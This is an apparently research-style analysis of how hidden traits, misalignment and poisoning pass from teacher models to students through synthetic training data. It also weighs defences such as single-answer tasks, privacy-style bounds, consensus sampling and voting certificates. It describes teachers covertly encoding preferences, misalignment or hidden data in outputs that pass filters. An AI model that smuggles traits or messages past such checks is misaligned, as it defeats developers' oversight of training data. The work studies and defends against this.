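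A strict format also limits how much signal an example can carry. If the filter permits $N$ different outputs for a task, a response carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. This is about 100 bits for the number lists and 1 bit for an answer that must be "yes" or "no". But 10,000 yes-or-no answers can carry up to 10,000 bits, and picking out one trait from a list of a thousand takes only about 10. A stricter format therefore can't guarantee that the data carry no trait unless it permits exactly one output for each task, which makes the limit $\log_2 1 = 0$.

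Fixing the meaning of each response isn't enough to rule out a trait. Gisler and colleagues accepted only faithful paraphrases, but a sentence can be paraphrased faithfully in many ways, and the teacher models that preferred dolphins or eagles passed those preferences to their students through their choice of paraphrase.

### One permitted answer

Suppose a developer wants to teach a student to break numbers into their prime factors. A random number generator draws 10,000 numbers before the teacher gets involved. For each number, the teacher must write the prime factors in ascending order, separated by "×", with no spaces or comments. Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so each number has exactly one permitted answer. For 8,051, it is "83×97".

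The teacher still does useful work, because finding the prime factors of a large number is much harder than checking them. The filter only has to multiply the factors together and confirm that each one is prime.

If the teacher solves every task, the dataset is

$$X = \{(x_1, c(x_1)), \dots, (x_n, c(x_n))\},$$

where $x_i$ is a task and $c(x_i)$ is its only permitted answer. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the teacher. For every possible dataset $d$, then,

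$$\Pr(X = d \mid \text{teacher with the trait}) = \Pr(X = d \mid \text{teacher without it}).$$

The KL divergence is zero and stays zero however many examples the developer adds. The proof doesn't depend on any particular trait, so nobody needs a list of traits to check for. It holds for every student and training method, even if the teacher were trying to influence the student.

This guarantee covers only the teacher's influence. A student trained on thousands of bare factorizations might start answering everything curtly, which the developer might dislike, but the same would have happened if a simple factoring program had supplied the answers.

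The guarantee fails if the teacher chooses the tasks. Suppose the teacher makes up the numbers as well as factoring them. Every answer can still be correct and the only one permitted, but the teacher's preference for owls may affect which numbers it chooses. There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, so the choice of one can carry up to 13 bits. The developer is then in effect training on the teacher's number lists again, with a factorization attached to each number. Many real pipelines have this problem because developers often ask a teacher to write both the questions and the answers.

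The guarantee also fails if the teacher influences which answers survive. Suppose the developer again draws the tasks at random, but the teacher gets some wrong and the filter deletes those. If a teacher without the trait fails 10% of the tasks and one with the trait fails 12%, the divergence per task is

$$0.12\ln\frac{0.12}{0.10} + 0.88\ln\frac{0.88}{0.90} \approx 0.0021 \text{ nats}.$$

Over 10,000 tasks, this adds up to 21 nats. To someone who knows the original list of tasks, the pattern of gaps is typically about a billion times as probable if the teacher has the trait as if it doesn't. This is true even though every answer in the file is correct and the filter has made no mistakes. The proof therefore no longer applies, although a student might well learn nothing from the gaps.

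The developer can restore the guarantee by getting the missing answers from another source, so that every task stays in the dataset. The developer can also use the dataset only if the teacher solves every task. The contents are then the same for any teacher that succeeds, so the trait can affect only whether there is a dataset, which is at most one bit of information.

The teacher can't have even small choices. If it can decide the order of the examples, put spaces around the "×" or explain its working, it again has more than one permitted output. Developers often want the student to learn from explanations, but a correct answer can be explained in many ways. Because of this, Cloud and colleagues' misaligned teacher was able to pass on its misalignment through correct solutions to maths problems.

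Sorting a list of different numbers or solving a puzzle with a unique solution can meet the single-answer condition. A conversation, an essay or a computer program usually can't, and these are the kinds of text for which developers most need a teacher. For these, Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Both require information about the source that a filter cannot get from the examples.

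## What would a formal guarantee of trait-free data say?

The list of prime factorizations had exactly the same probability whether or not the teacher had the trait. A conversation or an essay can't meet that standard, because a teacher has many acceptable ways to write one. Differential privacy suggests a weaker standard, in which the probability of the hospital publishing a given count can change by only a small, bounded amount when Maria's record is added or removed. A guarantee about traits could similarly limit how much the trait changes the probability of a given conversation or essay.

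### A working definition

Let $G_1$ be the whole process that produces the training data when the teacher has the trait, including the choice of tasks, the teacher's answers and any filtering. Let $G_0$ be the same process with a teacher that differs only in lacking the trait. The guarantee is that, for every set $S$ of possible datasets,

$$\Pr[G_1 \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[G_0 \in S] + \delta,$$

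and that the inequality also holds with $G_1$ and $G_0$ swapped. The set $S$ might contain every dataset in which 7 is the most common number, or every dataset with a certain pattern of gaps. One direction of the inequality limits how much more likely the trait can make something. The other limits how much less likely it can make something, such as an honest answer.

This working definition, provisionally named "trait indistinguishability", is assembled from existing ones in privacy and copyright. A small example is the teacher that writes 7 with probability 60% and 3 with probability 40%, compared with one that writes them equally often. The largest ratio between the two teachers' probabilities is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, for the number 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 1.25 \approx 0.22$ for a single number. For ten numbers, the largest ratio is $1.25^{10} \approx 9.3$, so $\varepsilon \approx 2.2$.

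### Why the bound covers every student

Suppose a developer trains a student on the data and then gives it a suspicious file to deal with. If training and testing involve no randomness, every possible dataset either leads to a student that deletes the file or leads to one that doesn't. The datasets that lead to deletion form a set, so the definition applies to it directly. If training does involve random choices, the same argument works for each way those choices could turn out, and therefore for the average. With $\delta = 0$,

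$$\Pr[\text{student deletes} \mid G_1] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{student deletes} \mid G_0].$$

The argument doesn't depend on the student's starting weights, optimizer, LoRA rank or system prompt, so the bound holds for any choice of these, including base models that don't exist yet. This is the post-processing property of differential privacy, with a student in place of a data analyst. The argument fails only if the developer uses the teacher again, for example to judge the student's answers. A second dataset from the same teacher adds its own $\varepsilon$ to the total.

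The bound also limits the change in percentage points. With $\delta = 0$, no behaviour's rate can differ by more than

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} = \tanh(\varepsilon/2).$$

*Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) makes a similar conversion for private synthetic data. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the trait could change how often a behaviour appears by at most 10 percentage points. A behaviour that would appear 45% of the time without the trait could appear at most 55% of the time with it, and one that would appear once in a thousand times could appear at most 1.22 times in a thousand.

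The same bound limits attempts to find the trait in the data. If SALVE named owls in 1% of its runs on a neutral teacher's lists, it could name them in at most about 1.2% of its runs on the owl-loving teacher's lists. An auditor who initially estimated a 20% chance that the teacher had the trait could raise that estimate to at most about 23% by studying the data, whatever method they used.

The guarantee compares two outcomes without ensuring that either is good. A student whose base model is already sycophantic can stay sycophantic, since it would also have stayed sycophantic with the other teacher's data.

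### Pufferfish and attribute privacy

The closest general model for this definition is Kifer and Machanavajjhala's *Pufferfish* framework, which they designed for secrets that differential privacy doesn't fit. The data holder must specify the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that nobody should be able to tell apart, and the assumptions about how the data arose. The bound then applies to each pair. For example, a hospital could choose the pair "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" but leave out "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy". Readers could then learn that Bob is ill but not what he has. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) describes ordinary differential privacy as the special case in which the pairs are all databases that differ in one record and the holder makes no assumptions about the data.

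In trait indistinguishability, the pair is "the teacher has the trait" and "the teacher lacks it", and the assumptions are the descriptions of the two generators. Kifer and Machanavajjhala argue that some assumptions are unavoidable, because data released under a definition without any would be hardly more useful than no data. They also warn that their framework allows bad definitions, such as one that assumes every attacker has the same beliefs.

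A trait belongs to the source of the data, and *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) adapts Pufferfish to secrets of this kind. For example, an insurer's pricing model might reveal what share of its customers are women, even if it reveals nothing about any one customer. The paper defines one guarantee for facts about a particular dataset and another for facts about the distribution behind it. In its example of the second, the secret is whether a chemical process adds a compound with probability 0.2 or 0.8. A teacher's trait is similar, because it changes how likely the teacher is to write each example. The paper also explains that deleting the sensitive column doesn't protect the secret, because other columns are correlated with it. Permitted text can be correlated with a trait in the same way.

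The guarantee for distributions requires a data holder to know how every attribute depends on the others, and nobody could write that down for ordinary prose. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) requires this knowledge only for the secret properties, but it would still be hard to get for a trait such as sycophancy.

Guarantees about averages can also fail when someone publishes from the same data twice. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that takes a real dataset, adds a decoy for which the secret has the opposite answer, and publishes the two in a fixed order. Nobody can tell which one is real, so the secret doesn't leak. If the process runs again with a new decoy, the real dataset is probably the one that appears both times.

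Teachers could cause the same problem. Suppose that training in a trait makes each teacher always write one digit, chosen at random for that teacher, while a teacher without the trait picks each digit at random. One digit reveals nothing to someone who doesn't know which digit the training produced. Two digits reveal a lot, because they always match if the teacher has the trait and match one time in ten if it doesn't. A definition that averaged over all teachers with the trait would miss this. Trait indistinguishability compares two particular generators, so the epsilons for independent datasets add. Bai and colleagues prove that the losses of Pufferfish guarantees add up in this way only if the guarantees satisfy inequalities like those of differential privacy.

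### A lesson from copyright

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compared a model with a reference model for a different purpose. They wanted to show that a model would not reproduce a copyrighted work from its training data. Their condition, near access-freeness, compares the model with a "safe" one that had no access to the work. If the condition holds with $k$ bits, then for any prompt $x$ and any set $V$ of outputs, such as everything too similar to a certain song,

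$$p(V \mid x) \le 2^{k}\,p_{\text{safe}}(V \mid x).$$

The probability that a safe model would reproduce a whole song by accident is tiny, so even a fairly large $k$ leaves the risk small. Vyas and colleagues note that a leak of a few bits is unlikely to infringe copyright but could seriously violate someone's privacy. Traits are closer to the privacy case, since about 10 bits are enough to pick one trait out of a thousand.

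The condition also applies to one response at a time. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model can satisfy it for any $k$ above zero and still let a user reconstruct the entire training set by asking many questions. For example, a model might answer each prompt with "heads" or "tails", while its safe counterpart tosses a fair coin. With $k = 0.01$, the model may say "heads" up to 50.35% of the time, so it can lean slightly towards heads if a certain bit of the training data is 1 and towards tails if it is 0. One answer reveals almost nothing about the bit, but after a million answers the lean is about seven times the typical random variation, which is enough for the user to identify the bit.

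Cohen's alternative compares everything a user produces with the model to what the same user would have produced with a model trained without the work. Trait indistinguishability similarly bounds the whole dataset. If a developer could show only that each response was nearly as probable under one teacher as under the other, the guarantee would weaken with every example.

### How small the difference has to be

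Hu and colleagues' measurements make it possible to calculate how far real data are from meeting such a guarantee. They concern average log-probabilities, so the calculation uses KL divergence in place of $\varepsilon$. Pinsker's inequality converts the total divergence $D$ between two sources into a limit on the change in any behaviour's rate:

$$|\Pr[\text{behaviour} \mid G_1] - \Pr[\text{behaviour} \mid G_0]| \le \sqrt{D/2}.$$

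For a limit of 10 percentage points, $D$ for the whole dataset must be at most $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$ nats. At roughly 40 tokens per list, 10,000 number lists contain about 400,000 tokens, so the average per token must be at most $0.02/400{,}000 = 5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* measured a gap of 0.106 nats per token between the animal prompts and the default prompt, which is about two million times that limit.

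| Largest permitted change | Total budget (nats) | Budget per token (nats) | Measured gap ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.02 | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | 2 million |
| 5 points | 0.005 | $1.25 \times 10^{-8}$ | 8 million |
| 1 point | 0.0002 | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 212 million |

At the measured rate, a single token would use five times the 10-point budget. If the true divergence were a hundredth of the measured gap, the budget would last 19 tokens, or half of one list.

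Divergence grows with the square of a small change in probability, so cutting it by a factor of two million means cutting the teacher's shift in token probabilities by a factor of only about 1,400. For a choice between two equally likely tokens, a gap of 0.106 nats corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 73%, and the budget allows a shift from 50% to 50.016%. Removing suspicious numbers would still fall far short of that reduction.

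A tighter inequality wouldn't lower the limit of 10 percentage points by much. If many tiny independent differences add up to 0.02 nats, the best possible test can still flag one source about 8 points more often than the other.

The KL budget is too loose for rare but dangerous behaviours. If a student trained on the neutral teacher's data would destroy files once in a thousand tasks, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows that rate to rise to just over 12 in a thousand, while a bound of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ allows only 1.22 in a thousand.

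Meeting the budget guarantees that the student's behaviour stays within the limit, but behaviour can also stay within the limit when the data exceed the budget. The two Llama students barely changed their favourite animals after training on lists that far exceeded it. Missing the budget therefore means only that this proof can't show the data are safe. A guarantee limited to certain students and training methods might permit much larger differences, but it would require a proof about how those students learn.

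### Why private training of the teacher isn't enough

Developers already know how to train a teacher with differential privacy, and the student then inherits the guarantee. In *Private Speech Classification without Collapse*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher this way on 20,000 voice recordings, had it label 5,000 others, and trained a student on those labels. They treated only the student as fit for release.

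But the guarantee only limits how much the student would change if one of the 20,000 recordings were missing, and a trait rarely depends on one example. The epsilon for a group grows in proportion to its size, so if 1,000 examples taught the teacher its trait and $\varepsilon = 1$ for each, the epsilon for all of them together is 1,000. The probability of an outcome with those examples could then differ from its probability without them by a factor of $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$. Even the 150 tasks that taught Dang and colleagues' teacher to delete things would give a factor of about $10^{65}$.

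Cohen found the same problem with copyright. He proved that private training protects careful users from accidental copying only if no more than one item in the training data derives from any given work. A song that appears in a thousand places therefore gets far less protection.

A developer could try to compensate with a much smaller epsilon. An epsilon of 0.2 for a group of 1,000 examples requires an epsilon of 0.0002 for each example. Wen and colleagues found that at $\varepsilon = 0.12$, a guarantee about 600 times weaker, their audio-only teacher learned to give the same answer for every recording. A teacher with vastly more data could tolerate more noise, but it also couldn't learn anything else that only 1,000 examples taught.

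Some traits don't come from the protected examples. The teacher model's preference for owls came from an instruction given after training, so privacy protections during training would not have prevented it. The unit of protection therefore has to be the trait, whatever produced it, and the definition has to compare a teacher that has the trait with one that doesn't.

### Finding a teacher without the trait

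That comparison is easy to set up in the laboratory, where the researchers instructed the teacher to love owls and can remove the instruction. But nobody instructed Qwen3-32B to be sycophantic, and there is no obvious version of it without the sycophancy. Qwen3-0.6B was far less sycophantic but also much less capable.

Vyas and colleagues describe several ways to get a safe model for copyright. A developer can retrain the model without the work, split the data in two so that at least one half lacks the work, use a small, carefully checked collection, or use only text older than the work. All of these require knowing which data contain the work. Nobody can identify which data contain a trait such as sycophancy, which people displayed in writing long before language models existed. In the OLMo 3 experiment, deleting the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy didn't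 reduce it.

Even in the laboratory, it isn't fully clear which reference to use. Qwen with its default prompt and Qwen with an empty prompt are both reasonable choices of a teacher with no favourite animal. The gap in Hu and colleagues' data is 0.106 nats per token measured against the default prompt and 0.113 measured against the empty one. The difference of 0.007 is 140,000 times the budget per token, so switching between two trait-free references can change the measured gap by far more than the guarantee would allow.

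One reply is to guarantee only that the new data are almost as safe as data from a reference model, which could be one that people have used and tested for years. The
guarantee's value would then depend on that testing, which is the kind of evidence a certificate was meant to replace, but the developer would have to test only one model instead of every dataset. Kalai and colleagues propose another option, which is to use several models without knowing which of them are safe.

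Choosing a reference does at least remove the need to list traits, because a bound between two generators covers every difference between them, including those nobody has noticed. Egan and colleagues point out that existing ways of preventing the transfer require the developer to know which trait is being transferred.

### Keeping the skills

A guarantee that covers every difference also limits how much better the student can get at solving equations, because that is a behaviour too. If the guarantee keeps every behaviour within 10 percentage points, a student of the new teacher can solve at most 10 percentage points more of the equations than a student of the reference. Using a strong teacher would then be pointless if the reference were weak.

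A guarantee that held for every possible pair of teachers would be even less useful. The method in *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) randomly changes some of the teacher's labels. In its basic form, with two possible labels and $\varepsilon = 1$, the student sees the teacher's real choice 73% of the time. This limits what one label can reveal about the teacher, including its traits, but the information revealed adds up over the dataset. To keep the total for 10,000 labels within 0.02 nats for any two teachers, the method could show the real choice only 50.05% of the time. About 5,005 labels would then match the teacher's, compared with 5,000 for coin tosses, so the student would learn almost nothing.

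Kifer and Machanavajjhala foresaw this problem. If a hospital had to make a table with no cancer patients look like one with 10,000, nobody could use the result to count cancer patients. They propose hiding only the differences between chosen pairs of possibilities. For a teacher, the developer would hide whether it is "skilled and sycophantic" or "skilled and not sycophantic", but not whether it is "skilled" or "unskilled", just as the hospital let readers learn that Bob was ill.

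But a developer who had a skilled teacher without the trait could use it to write the data. The guarantee is worth having only if this teacher is too slow or expensive to write everything, or if nobody has to build it. Differential privacy meets the second condition, because the proof covers a count without Maria even though the hospital never publishes one. The proof about prime factors didn't need a real teacher without the trait either. For open-ended text, nobody has found a comparable argument.

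It may also be impossible to remove a trait without changing a skill. Suppose users' corrections are right 70% of the time. A good teacher accepts 70% of them, and a slightly sycophantic one accepts 80%. Counting only whether the teacher accepts, the divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.7} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.026 \text{ nats},$$

so a single conversation exceeds the budget for the whole dataset. A developer could hide the difference by making acceptance random, but then the student would not learn when a user is right. Zhang and colleagues' methods have a similar cost. For secrets about the distribution, they add noise in proportion to how strongly the secret influences the published answer, so an answer that depends heavily on the secret needs a lot of noise.

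Choosing a more similar reference makes the bound easier to meet but the guarantee narrower. Zhao and Zhong found that similarity between two teachers' number lists partly predicts which traits transfer to one another. A teacher that loves green may therefore write much the same numbers as one that loves emerald. If a developer used the green-loving teacher as the reference, the emerald-loving teacher's data might come close to meeting the bound, and the student could still learn to love green.

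## Which existing methods come closest to such a guarantee?

A developer rarely has a teacher that differs from the real one only in lacking the trait. Several existing methods instead use many models or many sources of data, and assume that not all of them have the trait. Researchers designed these methods for other problems, such as hidden messages, privacy and sabotaged training data, so their guarantees are not quite the same as trait indistinguishability.

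### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that a response is more likely to be safe if several models could have written it. Their algorithm, consensus sampling, uses *k* models. The developer believes that at least *s* of them are safe but doesn't need to know which. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one of the *k* models at random and has that model write a response $y$.
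2. It calculates how probable $y$ is under each of the *k* models.
3. It accepts $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)},$$

which is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities divided by the average of all *k*. If it rejects $y$, it starts again, and after *R* rejections it gives no response.

Suppose there are three models and $s = 2$, and two models give a response a probability of 0.02 while the third gives it 0.5. The two smallest probabilities average 0.02 and all three average 0.18, so the algorithm accepts the response with probability 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. If all three models gave the response a probability of 0.02, the algorithm would always accept it.

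The third model's high rating makes the response more likely to come up in step 1 but less likely to pass step 3, and these effects cancel exactly. In any one round, the chance that the response comes up and passes is 0.18 × 0.11 = 0.02. The chance would still be 0.02 if the third model rated the response at 0.9.

In general, a response's chance of coming up and passing in one round is the average of its *s* smallest probabilities. That can't be more than its average probability under any *s* of the models, including the safe ones. There are at most *R* rounds. Take any set $U$ of unsafe responses, and let $r_1, \dots, r_s$ be the *s* lowest of the models' chances of writing something in $U$. The algorithm's chance of giving a response in $U$ is then at most

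$$R \times \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_s}{s},$$

or *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. If two models write sabotaged code once in a million times and the third always does, then at $R = 3$ the algorithm releases sabotaged code at most three times in a million. Nobody has to define $U$ or be able to recognize an unsafe response, because the bound holds for every set.

The theorem is useful only if at least *s* models are safe on a given prompt. If all the models share a fault, the output will have it too. The developer also needs the probability that each model assigns to the others' responses, and commercial services often reveal only some of these probabilities.

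To get a response at all, the safe models must also overlap, meaning that they give similar probabilities to the same responses. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2 (where 1 means identical), the chance of no response is at most $0.9^R$. At $R = 3$, up to 73% of prompts could get no response. Getting this bound below 1% takes $R = 44$, which also allows up to 44 times the average risk of the safest models.

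Two models' distributions over long responses tend to overlap very little. If one model chooses 7 over 3 with a probability of 60% and another with a probability of 50%, the models seem similar, but their distributions over sequences of 1,000 such choices overlap by less than 1%. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for short, tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula. They also suggest training models to stay close to a small common model.

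The image test used much more favourable conditions. Two sources produced ordinary images, and the third invisibly encoded a made-up credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would release one of these encoded images a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never released one, and the share of prompts that got no image fell from 37% at $R = 1$ to zero at $R = 4$. But the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

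*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes consensus sampling for giving no response too often, and points out that a bad model can make the algorithm less likely to accept safe responses by rating them very low. The paper's alternative always gives a response, because it chooses one of the rejected responses if none has been accepted after *R* rounds. This adds to the risk bound the chance of reaching this last stage times the chance that the chosen response is unsafe. If each round has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a response, the algorithm reaches the last stage 98% of the time at $R = 20$. The new bound is therefore weakest when the models overlap least, which is when the original algorithm would usually have given no response.

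### From one response to a dataset

Consensus sampling also limits how much information the bad models can put into a response. Kalai and colleagues prove that the bad models' influence amounts to choosing one of $R$ responses written by the safe models, or choosing none. This choice among $R + 1$ options can carry at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits.

At $R = 3$, this is 2 bits, far too little to hide a credit card number. But the guarantee for each response doesn't cover a whole dataset, because 10,000 responses could carry up to 20,000 bits, more than enough to single out a trait. Even $R = 1$ allows one bit per response, because the bad models can still affect which prompts get no response.

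In principle, a developer could treat the entire dataset as a single response. $U$ could then be the set of all datasets that would make a certain student delete files. At $R = 3$ and $s = 2$, the algorithm would be at most three times as likely to produce such a dataset as the two safest teachers are on average. This bound would hold for every student, and the bad models could add only 2 bits in total. The bound would provide half of trait indistinguishability, since it limits how much more likely a behaviour can become but not how much less likely. However, the safe teachers would have to give similar probabilities to the same 10,000 responses. Small differences between them add up over that much text, so the algorithm would almost certainly return nothing.

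### Learning only what several sources teach

Checking agreement one token at a time avoids discarding a whole response because of one disagreement. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) does this with Multi-Source Consensus Distillation. The developer takes several datasets that different suppliers have made for the same task and fine-tunes one copy of the base model on each. These copies, the teachers, together write a new response to every prompt in the datasets. The developer then trains a fresh copy of the base model on the new responses.

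The teachers' probabilities can be combined in more than one way. Under the minimum rule, the score of each possible next token $v$ is its lowest probability under any teacher:

$$\pi_{\min}(v) = \frac{\min_i \pi_i(v)}{\sum_u \min_i \pi_i(u)}.$$

The division makes the scores add up to 1 again, but it can weaken the protection. Suppose the base model names a panda 5% of the time and some other animal 95% of the time. One teacher has learned to name a panda 85% of the time, while the other still behaves like the base model. The lower of the two teachers' probabilities is 5% for the panda and 15% for other animals, so after division the panda gets 25%. That is less than the 45% from averaging the two teachers, but still five times the base rate, even though only one teacher favours pandas.

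The base-relative rule avoids this. It changes a token's score from the base model's probability only if every teacher has moved that probability in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes. In the example, the second teacher hasn't moved anything, so the panda's probability stays at 5%.

Narang and colleagues tested the base-relative rule on number lists with a hidden preference. Two sources taught the model to end its responses with a joke. One also contained lists from a model told to favour pandas, and the other, lists from a model told to favour eagles. The final student kept the joke ending in 86% of its responses. It named pandas 5.2% of the time and eagles 19.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% and 19.8% for the base model.

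A more practical test used four teacher models, all trained to classify requests to a digital assistant by what the user wanted. Three were also trained on dangerous medical advice, and the fourth on sound advice. The table shows how well different ways of combining the teachers worked.

| Method | Requests classified correctly | Bad medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.8% | 1.3% |
| Training on all the data together | 86.1% | 42.5% |
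| Averaging the teachers' changes in weights | 87.2% | 36.3% |
| Minimum rule | 87.8% | 16.3% |
| Base-relative rule | 86.9% | 3.8% |
| Student trained with the base-relative rule | 86.7% | 2.5% |

The student kept nearly all the skill and gave very little of the bad advice. Consensus sampling on whole responses, set to assume only one safe model, gave no bad advice but answered just one of the 80 medical questions.

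These results depend on the base model being safe to fall back on, as it was here. They also depend on the useful skill having more sources than any single harm. If $S_b$ is the set of sources that teach the benefit and $S_c$ is the set that cause harm $c$, the assumption is

$$|S_b| > \max_c |S_c|.$$

The medical test met this condition by four sources to three. When one source lacks a skill, the developer can require fewer teachers to agree, but this also lets harms pass more easily. In a test where three of four sources taught the joke ending, requiring all four teachers to agree produced no jokes in 128 responses, while requiring only three produced jokes in 104 of 128. When three teachers were trained on bad medical advice, requiring three to agree gave bad advice 45% of the time.

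The assumption is plausible for sabotage by one supplier or for an odd preference in one dataset. It is much less plausible for sycophancy, since larger models tend to be more sycophantic and several suppliers might use large models to write their data. STIFLE makes the opposite assumption about a single teacher's datasets on different tasks, and treats whatever they have in common as the possible trait. The sources in the medical test were also not truly independent, because the bad teachers all trained on the same data and differed only in the random choices made during training.

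Distillation can also weaken the protection. In another experiment, five of six teachers had learned bad medical advice. The combined teachers gave bad advice in 5 of 320 responses, but their student did so in 12 of 320 and lost some of the joke endings.

There is no proof that the student will lack a trait. The minimum rule divides by the teachers' overlap, so if they overlap by 90% at every token, it can raise each token's probability by a factor of up to 1/0.9. Over 40 tokens, a response could become 68 times as probable as it was under the teacher least likely to write it. Consensus sampling prevents this by sometimes giving no response.

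### Adding noise to the teachers' votes

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a method for protecting the privacy of training data. PATE splits sensitive records into separate parts and trains one teacher model on each. The teacher models vote on labels for public data. PATE then adds random noise to the vote counts and trains a student model on the public data with the winning labels.

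Suppose 180 of 250 teacher models classify a handwritten digit as a 7 and the other 70 classify it as a 1. Each record is used to train only one teacher, so changing a record can change at most one vote, for example making the count 179 to 71. With the noise Papernot and colleagues used, the 7 would still win more than 99% of the time, but nobody could tell from the result whether one vote had changed.

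Each label adds to the privacy loss, so the student gets only a few. With 100 labels, the digit-reading student was right 98.0% of the time, with $\varepsilon = 2.04$, compared with 99.2% for an ordinary model trained on all the data. With 1,000 labels, the student's accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while $\varepsilon$ rose to 8.03.

PATE is designed to protect individual training records. But its proof holds however much one record changes its teacher, so it also covers replacing the whole teacher. It therefore gives a real but weak guarantee against a trait that only one of the 250 teachers has. At $\varepsilon = 2.04$, such a trait could change the rate of a student's behaviour by up to 77 percentage points. The bound would rise to about $\varepsilon = 20$ if ten teachers had the trait, and there would be no protection if all 250 inherited it from the same base model.

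Later methods apply the idea to text by voting on each token. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) give one model a batch of prompts, each containing a different private text and a request for something similar. The software limits how much each prompt can affect any token's score, averages the scores, and uses them to draw the next token at random. This random draw provides the privacy, so the averaged scores need no added noise. When a prompt with no private text gives nearly the same probabilities, the software draws the token from that prompt instead, which adds nothing to the privacy loss. In highly structured data, as few as 20% of tokens had to come from the private prompts.

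This method can produce thousands of examples, whereas earlier ones produced fewer than ten at reasonable privacy levels. It protects one source prompt, and the guarantee weakens as the private prompts supply more tokens. It does nothing about the model's own traits, because the same model answers every prompt, so its traits affect every vote.

*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) uses separately fine-tuned models instead. Its method, PMixED, moves each model's probabilities towards those of a public model and then averages them. To generate more tokens with the same total privacy loss, it has to move the probabilities closer to the public model's. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found that by a million tokens, PMixED kept only 1% to 3% of the gain its models would have got from the private data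 without privacy protection.

Their own method kept 98% of the corresponding gain at the same length. It trains 128 models on overlapping halves of the private data, and the secret is which model is the real one. The models vote on each token, and the software adds noise only where they disagree. At the strictest setting, a million tokens leak at most 0.00023 nats about the secret, far below the budget of 0.02 nats for a 10-point change in behaviour.

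But that limit covers only information about which half of the data was used, and a trait could be in both halves. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made some of the models memorize a planted phrase. The system still wrote out the phrase, even though its output gave no measurable clue to whether the real model had memorized it. They write, "Inference privacy is not content protection." A trait shared by all 128 models would add no disagreement between them, so it would need no noise and would pass into the output.

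### Certificates against poisoned examples

Poisoning means adding or changing training examples to make a model misbehave. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, defend against it by dividing the training data into separate parts, called shards, and training a model on each. The models then vote, this time without noise. A poisoned example is in only one shard, so it can change at most one vote, which narrows the gap between the top two answers by at most 2. If those answers have $V_1$ and $V_2$ votes, then no change to *k* examples can alter the winner as long as

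$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

With 400 votes to 60, for example, no set of 169 changes can alter the answer. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of their test images of handwritten digits against more than 500 inserted examples, but on a harder set of photographs, they could certify half against only nine. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger, provided the attack depends on poisoned training data.

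Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to text. They also certified a weaker property, that an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output, since many changes of wording do no harm. In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 shards and trained one model on each. For a typical request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different tool. The models chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% without the training. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

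A certificate that tolerates up to 249 poisoned examples is little use against a teacher that wrote all 50,000. As Narang and colleagues point out, a bad source can corrupt every example it contributes. A developer could respond by making each source its own shard, so that the certificate counts bad sources instead of bad examples. With five sources, a token that wins the vote 4 to 1 would still win if any one source were replaced, and a token that wins 5 to 0 would still win if any two were replaced.

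This could in principle certify a whole dataset. Suppose the developer fixes the tasks in advance and the models choose every token by vote, with no randomness. If the winner leads by at least three votes at every token, replacing any one source leaves the first token unchanged. The other models then receive the same text before voting on the second token, so that token stays the same too, and so on to the end. The dataset would be identical whatever that source had contributed, so the divergence would be zero, as it was for the prime factorizations.

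Getting such a lead at every token is difficult. The developer can't simply delete the responses that fall short, because the bad source's votes help determine which ones do. In a test on ordinary conversations with 20 shards, Ghitu and Wicker could certify an average of only about eight tokens against one poisoned example, even with their best voting scheme. The approach may therefore suit short answers with an obvious best wording, but not essays. It would also miss a trait that all the sources share.

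### Evidence without proof

If every available model might have the trait, the developer has to rely on evidence about the particular teacher and student. This evidence can't rule out traits that nobody has tested for, but most of it is easy to collect, and it can reveal problems that the developer wouldn't find by checking whether models agree.

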